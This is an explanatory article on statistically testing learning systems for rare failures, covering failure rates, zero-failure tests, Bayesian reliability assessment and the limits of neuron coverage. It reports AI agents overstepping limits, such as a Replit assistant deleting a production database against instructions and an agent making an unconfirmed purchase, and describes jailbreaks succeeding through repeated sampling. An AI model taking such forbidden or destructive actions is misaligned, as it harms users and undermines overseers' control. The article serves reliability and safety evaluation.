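# Testing learning systems for rare failures: why the last fraction of a percent is hard to find and remove

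## What is a rare failure, and when does it matter?

A learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules that people wrote. Examples include language models, which generate text in reply to a prompt; software agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer; and the systems that steer self-driving cars. A failure is an output or action outside the bounds that the developer or user has set. A failure is rare if people can test the system at length without seeing it, but still encounter it once the system is in wide use.

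Failures become rare partly because developers succeed in reducing them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that freshly trained language models tend to produce undesirable outputs frequently, and that further training and safeguards then make those outputs improbable. The outputs move into the tail of the distribution, its rare and extreme end, without necessarily disappearing. Models also handle far more queries in use than in testing. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with released models that might process billions of queries a day.

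Suppose an agent does 1,000,000 tasks a day, sorting files, answering mail and changing database records. In 1 task in 100,000, it takes a damaging action that nobody asked for, such as deleting a folder unrelated to the task. That is about 10 damaging actions a day. This agent is invented, but real ones have done similar things. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live production database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Neither account includes the number of tasks that went well, so we can't calculate a failure rate from either.

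### Failure rates and nines

The failure rate is the probability of a failure on one use drawn from a stated distribution of uses. For a released system, the distribution that matters is usually the operational distribution, the mix of inputs and circumstances in real use, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) represents this profile as a list of probabilities, one for each class of input, and counts one complete input to an agent workflow as one use.

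That choice of unit changes the numbers a good deal. If each step of a task succeeds with the same probability, the whole task succeeds with roughly that probability raised to the number of steps. VentureBeat gives this rule in an article on the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's phrase "March of Nines". If a task takes 20 steps and the example agent may fail only 1 task in 100,000, each step may fail only about once in 2,000,000 times.

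Written out, the failure rate is a weighted sum over inputs:

p = Σ P(x) · e(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that input x comes up in use, and e(x) is the probability that the system fails on it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives this sum for a deterministic program, which either always fails on a given input or never does, so e(x) is 0 or 1. A language model usually picks its words at random according to probabilities that it computes, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next, and e(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability, meaning the probability that one fixed input produces a given behaviour when the model's answer is sampled. The sum also shows that a failure rate depends on the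 inputs as well as the model, so two people who give the same model different inputs can see different rates.

A failure mode is a set of failures that share a cause or a triggering condition. The number of failure modes is a poor guide to the failure rate, because a system with dozens of modes that users rarely trigger can fail less often than one with a single mode that they trigger every day. Zhao makes the same point about counting bugs in conventional software.

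Engineers often express low failure rates in nines. A success rate of 90% has one nine, 99% has two and 99.9% has three. For a failure rate p, the number of nines is −log₁₀ p, so 99.5% success has 2.3 nines. At 99.9% success, a system fails 1,000 times in a million uses, and at 99.999% it fails 10 times. Here, raising the success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point cuts failures a hundredfold. The example agent has five nines, which would be excellent for a spelling checker. For aircraft, Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

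### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Each term in the sum is a product, so p can be small in two ways. Either P(x) is tiny and e(x) is large, or the other way round.

The example agent could have either of two rare faults. It might mishandle any folder with a line break in its name and delete the neighbouring folder every time, but only 1 task in 100,000 involves such a folder. Or it might fail on requests to free up disk space, which make up a tenth of all tasks. Its plans for these are nearly always sensible, but once in 10,000 such requests, the plan it happens to sample includes deleting a folder still in use. In either case, users would lose about 10 folders a day.

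| | Rare input | Rare output |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that meet the condition | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance of failure on such a task | 1 (every time) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Overall failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Result of rerunning a task that failed | It fails again | It almost always succeeds |
| Test that suits it | Many different inputs, few answers to each | Many answers to the same input |

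A tester who draws tasks at random from real use, and takes one answer to each, has the same chance of seeing a failure in both columns. The chances differ under more targeted methods, such as sampling one request many times. Sampling 10,000 answers to one disk-space request gives a 63% chance of catching the bad plan at least once, but taking as many answers to a request about an ordinarily named folder won't reveal the failure involving line breaks. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) describes these approaches as depth and breadth, and notes that standard safety benchmarks favor breadth, covering many prompts but typically taking only one to three answers to each.

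Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. They therefore propose measuring consistency as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of successes when the agent repeats one task. The measure equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. It works well for visibly erratic agents but is too coarse for the failure rates that matter here. A disk-space request with s = 0.9999 scores 0.9996, and a tester who repeats the request only a few times will nearly always record a perfect 1.

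Jones and colleagues define two better measures. Behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, so it counts inputs that routinely produce the failure. Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n inputs, answered once each, produces the failure. With a threshold of one half, behaviour frequency is 1 in 100,000 for the agent that fails on line breaks and zero for the agent that occasionally makes a bad plan, but their aggregate risks over a day's tasks are practically the same.

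Researchers have found failures involving both rare inputs and rare outputs. For rare outputs, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models that their developers had trained to be safe. Each model first answered every request once, choosing the most probable word piece at each step. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. The researchers then sampled 10,000 answers to each request at the model's ordinary level of randomness. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 63.9%. The most resistant of the five, Olmo-3-7B, went from 0.3% to 17.9%.

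These percentages count requests that drew a harmful answer at least once, so they are much higher than the share of answers that were harmful. An automatic judge also scored every answer, and a judge that wrongly flags even one answer in 10,000 will add requests to the count. Still, the jump is too large for a single answer to be much evidence of safety.

Failures are easier to demonstrate when the same inputs cause them reliably. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports tests of 34 models on RadSaFE-200, a set of clinical questions, in which dangerous errors were concentrated in a small group of questions. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and 33 of them gave an answer that the study classes as high-risk. On several questions, the high-risk error rate averaged above 60% across six ways of running the models, some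 of which gave the models evidence or let them look things up. A test set of this kind cannot show how often doctors would ask a model such questions.

### The arithmetic of scale

If a system fails with probability p on each use, n uses produce np failures on average. The chance of at least one failure is a different quantity. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent, all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and so

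chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which for small p is very nearly 1 − e^(−np).

If each use has a one-in-a-million chance of failure (p) and there are 1,000,000 uses a day (n), the expected number of failures per day is one, but the chance of at least one is 63%. The average is still one because some days have two or more failures, which offsets the 37% of days with none. Angell and colleagues use these figures in a footnote and approximate the probability of at least one failure as np, which gives 1. This approximation is accurate only when np is far below 1. For 10,000 uses, it gives 1%, and the exact answer is 0.995%.

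For the example agent, np is 10, meaning that it can be expected to take about 10 damaging actions a day, or 3,650 a year. The daily count will usually fall between 4 and 16. The chance of a day without any is about 1 in 22,000, so its operators could expect one such day in roughly 60 years. Yet a trial of 1,000 tasks before release would show no failures 99 times out of 100.

The formula for the probability of at least one failure is valid only if the uses are independent, but the expected number of failures, np, is correct either way. Broadwater also treats each answer as an independent trial, but calls this a practical approximation and warns that answers from a live service may be correlated, which would make the margins of error too narrow.

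### When the average rate is enough

Ten deleted folders a day may be a tolerable nuisance or a reason to withdraw the agent. The failure rate alone is not enough to determine which, because it is an average, and averages summarize only some kinds of harm well.

Christiano's *low stakes alignment* describes the favourable case. It calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. In the formal version, ρ bounds the value a single decision can destroy, and k is the number of decisions made before retraining can take account of a mistake. The aim is for the system to lose, over T decisions, at most a constant times ρk√T compared with one that behaves as intended. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the bound on average loss per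 decision shrinks over time. The bound is useful only if ρk, the total damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano has a proof of such a bound only for a simpler class of learning problems, and argues more loosely that neural networks should behave similarly.

Suppose the example agent's operators retrain it every week. They can expect about 70 damaging actions between versions. If each costs 20 dollars to put right from a backup, the total is 1,400 dollars, and they need to know almost nothing beyond the average. Now suppose that 1 damaging action in 1,000 destroys the only copy of a hospital's records. The failure rate is still 1 in 100,000. Such a loss happens about once every 100 days, so most weekly reports don't include one, and good behaviour afterwards can't restore the records. ρ is now enormous, because it has to cover the worst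 single decision rather than the typical one.

Even when failures are weighted by severity, frequent minor failures and rare grave ones can produce the same score. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's safety as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a minor violation counts 0.25 and a grave one counts 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks and one that commits grave violations in 1% of tasks both score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because violations are a "tail phenomenon" that averaging would hide, and they recommend treating safety as a hard constraint.

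Good average performance is also not enough if nobody recognises small harms as harms. Christiano himself gives the example of a world where every big change takes thousands of tiny steps. No single step is dangerous, but things can still deteriorate badly if people do not understand what the AI systems are doing.

Correlation between failures is another reason to look past the average rate. Every copy of a released model has the same parameters, so all copies tend to fail on the same inputs. If a popular program starts to put line breaks in folder names, all copies of the example agent begin deleting neighbouring folders on the same morning. Ten failures a day for a year and 3,650 failures on one day of the year give the same average rate, but the second may overwhelm the people who restore backups, and the failure-free days before it will have given them no warning. Correlation also makes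 a second model a weaker check than it appears. Two models that each fail on 1 input in 1,000 would both fail on only 1 in 1,000,000 if their failures were independent, but on 1 in 1,000 if they failed on the same inputs. The clinical questions look closer to the second case, because agreement among strong models tended not to be a safeguard on the questions that individual models got wrong.

An average failure rate assumes that inputs arrive in the proportions of ordinary use, so it doesn't measure the risk when an attacker chooses them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this difference to separate reliability, which can be studied under benign use, from security, which requires an analysis of a malicious actor. An attacker who knows about the line breaks can make the example agent fail on every task they send.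 The occasional bad plan is harder to exploit, but an attacker who sends the same disk-space request 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Anthropic describes the same danger for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. A technique may appear useless after thousands of attempts in an evaluation and still work after a million in the real world. The relevant measure for such attacks is what Jones and colleagues call the worst-query risk, the largest elicitation probability among all the inputs tried.

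## How many clean tests show that failures are rare?

Tests of a fairly reliable system often turn up no failures. The example agent would get through 10,000 test tasks without a damaging action 90% of the time, and an agent that never fails would do so every time. A clean run of 10,000 tasks therefore does little to tell the two agents apart, and the tester has to work out how many tasks would be enough.

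### The zero-failure test

A zero-failure test has a fixed size, and a system passes it only if no failure occurs. A system with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester takes p to be the rate they want to rule out and chooses n so that a system with that rate would rarely pass. If C is the confidence the tester wants, the chance of passing should be 1 − C:

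(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so n is about 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the example agent's tester needs about 300,000 clean tasks at 95% confidence and about 460,000 at 99%. Each further tenfold reduction in the claimed rate requires ten times as many clean tasks.

*Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula to plan tests of software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-checkout tills. Regulators are concerned that the software will take a minor for an adult. Showing with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of minors takes about 60 test cases without a failure, and showing that it catches at least 99.8% takes about 1,500. The paper treats the formula as a rule of thumb because it assumes that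 tests are independent and equally likely to fail, but real software fails more often on some people than on others.

The example agent's tester can avoid the problem of unequal tasks by drawing every task at random from real use, so that each draw has the same overall chance p of failing. If the tester instead runs 300 different tasks 1,000 times each, that yields 300,000 results, but there is only a 0.3% chance that any of the 300 tasks involves a folder with a line break in its name. An agent that fails on such folders would therefore nearly always pass. The formula also holds only if the grader notices every failure. If the grader overlooks half of them, the tester needs twice as many tasks.

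The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass only 5% of the time. People easily misread it as a 95% chance that an agent that has passed has a lower failure rate. Suppose a developer tests 100 agents, of which 99 fail on average once in 100,000 tasks and one never fails. About five of the 99 will pass by luck, along with the one that never fails, so about five of the six agents that pass have the failure rate the test was meant to rule out. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) contrasts this classical confidence with Bayesian confidence, which is the probability that the failure rate is below the bound. Bayesian confidence requires a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates that the assessor chooses before seeing the test results.

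Good systems often fail the test too. An agent that fails once in 1,000,000 tasks has a tenth of the claimed failure rate, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 tasks. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 6 million. Testers can reduce this problem by running a longer test and allowing one failure. At most one failure in about 475,000 tasks supports the same claim at the same confidence.

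| True failure rate | Chance of passing: no failures in 300,000 tasks | Chance of passing: at most one failure in 475,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 37% | 53% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 74% | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 97% | 99.9% |

The tester has to choose between these tests in advance. If they run 300,000 tasks, see one failure and only then decide to continue to 475,000, an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 gets two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

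Comparing two versions takes far more tasks. Suppose the developer thinks that retraining has halved the agent's failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. They want an 80% chance of detecting this, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction if there is none. The square root of a count of rare events has a standard deviation of about 0.5 whatever the average count, so the difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of about 0.71. To meet both requirements, the expected difference must be 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%), or 1.98. With n tasks for each version, this means

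√n · (√p₁ − √p₂) ≈ 1.98

and n comes to about 4.6 million tasks per version. The developer would then expect 46 failures from the old version and 23 from the new one. For an improvement of only a tenth, the same formula gives about 150 million tasks per version. Estimators that sample failures more often than they occur in use, and then correct for it, can bring such numbers down.

### Targets that no test can reach

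The example agent does 300,000 tasks in about seven hours of normal operation, so a determined developer could run the test. Aircraft software is much harder to test, because a typical requirement is a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the zero-failure formula, 95% confidence in that rate requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

The best-known statement of this problem is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. Their worked example is a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10 copies at once, about the most Butler and Finelli thought testers could usually afford, would reduce the average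 wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years. A test that stops at the first failure is also weak evidence. If it has only a 5% chance of rejecting a good system, it has more than a 50% chance of accepting one that is ten times worse. Waiting for a third failure reduces that chance to about 1%, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

These times are so long partly because a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.3 years. Software agents are closer to this case because a developer can run many copies at once and send them tasks faster than users would. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

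Reliability growth models are meant to reduce the amount of testing needed. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and repeat, then extrapolate from the failure rates observed so far to the rate of the latest version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs in an earlier experiment. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth, and its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line. If that trend continued, the program would meet the 10⁻⁹ target after 23 fixes, but the remaining bugs would be so rare by then that finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates also assume that the trend holds far beyond the data and that every fix works. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*,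 objects that the latest fix may have introduced a new fault. His conservative alternative is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the clean tests since the fix.

Another idea is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, Butler and Finelli get a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻². Testing for independence is no easier than testing the whole system. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and most likely see no joint failure.

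Experiments on less reliable programs give little support to the assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood explains that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. He also notes that redundancy did improve reliability in such experiments, but nobody could determine in advance by how much.

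In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers of self-driving cars would have to drive them hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Their benchmark was the US fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. For that rate, the zero-failure formula requires 275 million miles without a death at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would need 275 years to cover that distance. Paddock told the trade magazine Automotive Fleet that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million miles, and that even 10 million would not be enough. Human drivers would cover 10 million miles without a death 90% of the time.

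Fleets have driven much further since, but safety targets may be stricter than human performance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that Waymo alone had driven more than 20 million miles, and suggests that the eventual safety level will likely be 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. Demonstrating that level directly would take about 30 billion miles without a death.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) responded to RAND by suggesting that tests count crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are more common, since seat belts and air bags will still keep many of them from becoming fatal. He read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would then be enough. Thomas (2016) replied in the same thread that the test cars would have to meet the same conditions as the human drivers they were compared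 with, and equally often. Bishop's argument also assumes that automated cars' crashes are no deadlier than people's. A developer who counted the example agent's minor deletions would have to make a similar assumption about how often they turn into disasters.

### What a clean record says about the next period

Users may care less about a bound on the failure rate than about whether the system will keep working. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini gave a Bayesian argument, which Littlewood repeats in his 2000 paper, that a system that has run for some period without failure has only an even chance of getting through another period of the same length.

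The result follows from a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely before the test. After n clean tasks, the chance that the next m tasks are also clean is then very nearly

n / (n + m)

which is one half if m = n. If the example agent has completed 300,000 clean tasks, its chance of a clean first day, with 1,000,000 tasks, is 300,000/1,300,000, or 23%. This is compatible with having passed the zero-failure test, since a rate just below 1 in 100,000 would still mean almost 10 failures a day. For an 80% chance of a clean first day, the tester would need 4 million clean tasks.

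The prior is pessimistic. It gives a failure rate between 50% and 51% the same probability as one between 0% and 1%, and few people would release, or even test, a system they thought so likely to fail often. An assessor with good reasons to expect a low rate can therefore justify better odds.

### Adding what assessors knew before the test

Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference requires less detail. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) describe an assessor who states only how confident they are, before testing, that the failure rate is no higher than some very low target. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least confidence after the test.

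In the simplest case, the target is zero, and θ is the prior probability that the software is free of faults. The worst prior then puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on a failure rate just above the bound p. For confidence C, the number of clean tests is about

n = [ln(C / (1 − C)) + ln((1 − θ) / θ)] / p

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the system has no faults needs 75,000 clean tasks, and one who is 70% sure needs 210,000. At 50% the number is 294,000, almost the same as for the classical test, and at 10% it is 514,000. Most of the reduction in testing therefore comes from the assessor's prior belief.

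That belief is plausible for simple software, such as a small program that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Salako and Zhao don't extend it to self-driving cars, because those rely on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. For such systems, the assessor needs a target failure rate above zero. If the assessor is 70% sure before testing that the example agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000,000, about 233,000 clean tasks are enough. But the assessor must already have grounds for thinking that the agent is probably at least ten times better than the claim requires.

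It may be more credible to claim that a simple part of a system has no faults than that the whole system has none. Littlewood gives the example of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where a protection system with 100,000 lines of code has a much simpler, hard-wired backup. He supposes that the main system fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and that there is a 1% chance the backup is faulty, and multiplies the two to get one failure in a million demands. He pessimistically assumes that a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does. He also assumes that whether the backup is faulty is independent of whether the main system fails, which he finds more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently.

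The developer of the example agent could similarly add a short program that blocks deletions outside the folders named in a task. If the developer is 99% sure that this program works perfectly, the probability of a wrongful deletion falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million per task. However, this figure averages a 99% chance that the agent never deletes a wrong folder with a 1% chance that it might still do so as often as before.

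All of these calculations treat the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) drop this assumption in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* by adding a second unknown, λ, the probability that one failure is followed immediately by another. If λ equals the failure rate p, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, the system fails either every test or none, so it passes a run of any length with probability 1 − p. A system that fails 1 time in 10,000 would then pass with probability 99.99%, however long the run.

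This extreme case represents some ordinary mistakes. All the test cases may be too easy, or the grader may be unable to detect the failures. The example agent could pass any number of tests if they all came from a customer whose folder names never contain line breaks.

Even slight doubts about whether the tests are independent have a large effect. For software that cannot be fault-free, Salako and Zhao find that confidence rises with the number of clean tests, then falls towards zero. This happens because a longer clean run is less likely if failures are independent and have a low but nonzero rate, but remains just as likely if the test results are perfectly correlated. In one of their examples, 100,000 clean and independent tests support an upper bound on the failure rate of 4.7 in 100,000 at 99% confidence. If the assessor allows a 0.35% prior probability that the tests are positively correlated,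 the bound rises to 1 in 10.

If the software might be fault-free, confidence levels off instead of falling. With a 70% prior probability that the software is fault-free and a 5% probability of positive correlation, confidence can never exceed about 93%. A few failures can eventually help, because a mixture of failures and successes rules out perfect correlation, but the assessor then needs many more successes. An assessor can exclude some of these worst cases by drawing tasks from many customers and checking that the grader catches known failures, but not by collecting more clean results from the same test procedure.

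### Extending confidence in steps

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose an explanation for why aviation regulators can approve aircraft without billions of hours of testing. Commercial aircraft are required to be safe enough that no catastrophic failure is expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of a type. The Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights when they wrote, and a type's lifetime total could reach 100 million to a billion. Flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 flights.

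Suppose the software is fault-free with probability f, and otherwise fails on each flight with probability q. The chance of n flights without failure is

f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ

The first term doesn't shrink as n grows. If careful development and review justify an f of 0.99, the chance of a lifetime without failure is at least 99%. Regulators also want some protection in case the software has a fault, and 1,000 test flights provide almost none over a billion flights. But Rushby and colleagues argue that regulators don't need to be confident about the whole lifetime at the outset, only about perhaps the first six months of flying by a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports flying a larger fleet for the next six months, and so on.

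The forecast for each step uses a result from Strigini and Povyakalo's *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013), which sets q to the value that makes the forecast most pessimistic. With f at 0.9, the next period has at least a 97% chance of being clean if it is as long as the record so far, and at least a 93% chance if it is nine times as long. Under Littlewood and Strigini's prior, which gives no special weight to fault-freeness, these chances would be 50% and 10%.

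The argument therefore depends heavily on f, which comes from judgement. Rushby and colleagues propose estimating f by asking certifiers and examining how often similar software has failed. They present their account as a theory still to be tested. Littlewood had noted in his 2000 paper that little data existed on the reliability of software from any given development process.

For a learning system that almost certainly has faults, f is close to zero, and the chance of doubling the record without a failure is again roughly one half. If the example agent's operators begin with 10,000 clean tests and double the total seven times, to 1.28 million tasks, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives less than a 1% chance of seeing no failure along the way. Releasing the agent in stages can still limit the harm. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the first damaging action would come after about 100,000 tasks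 on average, and the operators could stop there, whereas an immediate full release would produce about 10 damaging actions on the first day. The operators would have to notice the failure quickly and be able to withdraw the agent, and the first users would have to accept the risk. Bishop and colleagues have formalised this kind of release for autonomous vehicles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes their approach as tying each stage of deployment to a conservative forecast over a limited future period.

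A larger fleet may also meet conditions that the smaller one never did. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows how much a clean record from an old setting can count in a new one if the assessor is 90% confident that the system will do no worse there. In its example, the assessor starts 80% confident that the system meets a target failure rate. Confidence rises to 84% after 200 clean driving scenarios in the new setting, and adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 90%.

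## Why do broad test suites miss rare failures?

A zero-failure test is stronger when it uses more random draws from real use. Many testers also rely on breadth, trying to run every part of a program, or every kind of input, at least once. This works fairly well for ordinary software, where a fault usually lies in particular lines of code, but less well for learning systems, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

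### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program that runs during a set of tests. Statement coverage counts lines, while branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions, so the tests must make each one come out both true and false. Testers who can't see the code often divide the inputs into classes, such as empty files, ordinary files and files too large to open, and try at least one input from each. The program should treat all the inputs in a class alike.

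*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a program with a bug that appears only if the input is the hexadecimal number deadbeef. Random 32-bit inputs would trigger it once in 4.3 billion tests on average. But a coverage report would list the lines behind that condition as never run, so the tester would know where to look. Full coverage doesn't show that a program is correct, because a line can work in one test and fail in another. For example, a line that divides by the number of files in a folder fails only when the folder is empty.

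A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and it performs nearly the same operations on every input. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code. The example agent's network runs the same lines whether it picks the right or wrong folder to delete.

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a small unit in the network that computes one number from the numbers it receives. It counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

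neuron coverage = (number of covered neurons) / (number of all neurons)

A single input can run all of a neural network's code while activating less than 10% of its neurons. The DeepXplore program therefore alters inputs to activate more neurons and make several similar networks disagree. If the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so testers don't have to work out the right answer by hand. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One network correctly steered a car left on one image, but steered it right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

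These discoveries don't show that coverage helped, because the program was also searching directly for disagreement. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raised a similar objection to several coverage measures, attributing the faults found in earlier studies to the search for misleading inputs rather than to high coverage.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether test suites with higher neuron coverage find more faults. They took two standard adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image until a network misjudges it, and added a reward for spreading activity over more neurons. Varying the reward produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks. For each combination of network, attack and threshold, they correlated a suite's coverage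 with the share of its images that the network misjudged. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

Part of this result follows from the design, because a search that gives more weight to coverage gives less to fooling the network. The attacks succeeded 65% of the time on average without a reward for coverage, and 35% with the largest reward. But a tester with a fixed budget faces the same trade-off, so the experiment is still good evidence against pursuing coverage for its own sake. Coverage-driven testing also doesn't clearly lead to better networks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which Yan and colleagues retrained networks on inputs from a coverage-driven tool. Coverage rose, but the networks' quality did not.

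Other researchers have tried to save the idea with more complex measures. *NPC* (2022) tracks paths of neurons that contribute to a decision. Its coverage was generally higher for test suites that produced more varied answers from the network, although some suites of only 100 tests showed the opposite. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), by Yuan and colleagues, introduced NLC, which adds up how much the outputs of the neurons in each layer vary, separately and together.

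Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that adding tests can lower NLC. If one neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had suggested ignoring tests that lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the same images changed NLC by up to 10.4%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

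Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence on language models in *Antidote or Placebo?*. They slightly altered 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly, producing one set that misled the model and another that did not. Adding the misleading texts to the test suite raised neuron coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than adding the harmless ones. BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, reached 100% coverage at the lowest threshold on the correctly classified texts alone, so no failure could have raised it further. Coverage was a better measure of variety, since it generally rose when the texts were more diverse. Testers can therefore use low coverage as a sign that their inputs are too much alike, but high coverage is a poor guide to whether failures remain.

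### Failures that need several conditions at once

Neuron coverage also counts neurons one at a time, while a failure may depend on several being active together. Pei and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to the colour red. The network mistakes a clown's face for a car only when both neurons are active. Photographs of ordinary faces and red cars would cover both neurons without activating them together, so the tests would miss the failure.

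Covering combinations of neurons quickly becomes impractical. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and each is either on or off, there are about 2 million possible states of pairs and 1.3 billion of triples. Ren and colleagues left this type of measure out of their experiments because of the computation it requires.

Combinations of input conditions cause the same difficulty. Suppose the example agent deletes a wrong folder only if the folder is on a shared drive, its name contains an accented letter, the disk is nearly full, another program has one of the files open, and the user has asked for a summary afterwards. If each condition holds in a tenth of all tasks and the conditions are independent, all five hold in 1 task in 100,000. A suite of 1,000 random tasks would look thorough, with about 100 examples of each condition and 10 of each pair, but it would have only about a 1% chance of including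 a task with all five.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. If each condition has 5 possible values, a failure that requires particular values of 8 conditions appears on average in 1 of 5⁸ = 390,625 tests that choose the values uniformly at random. A tester would need about 1.2 million such tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

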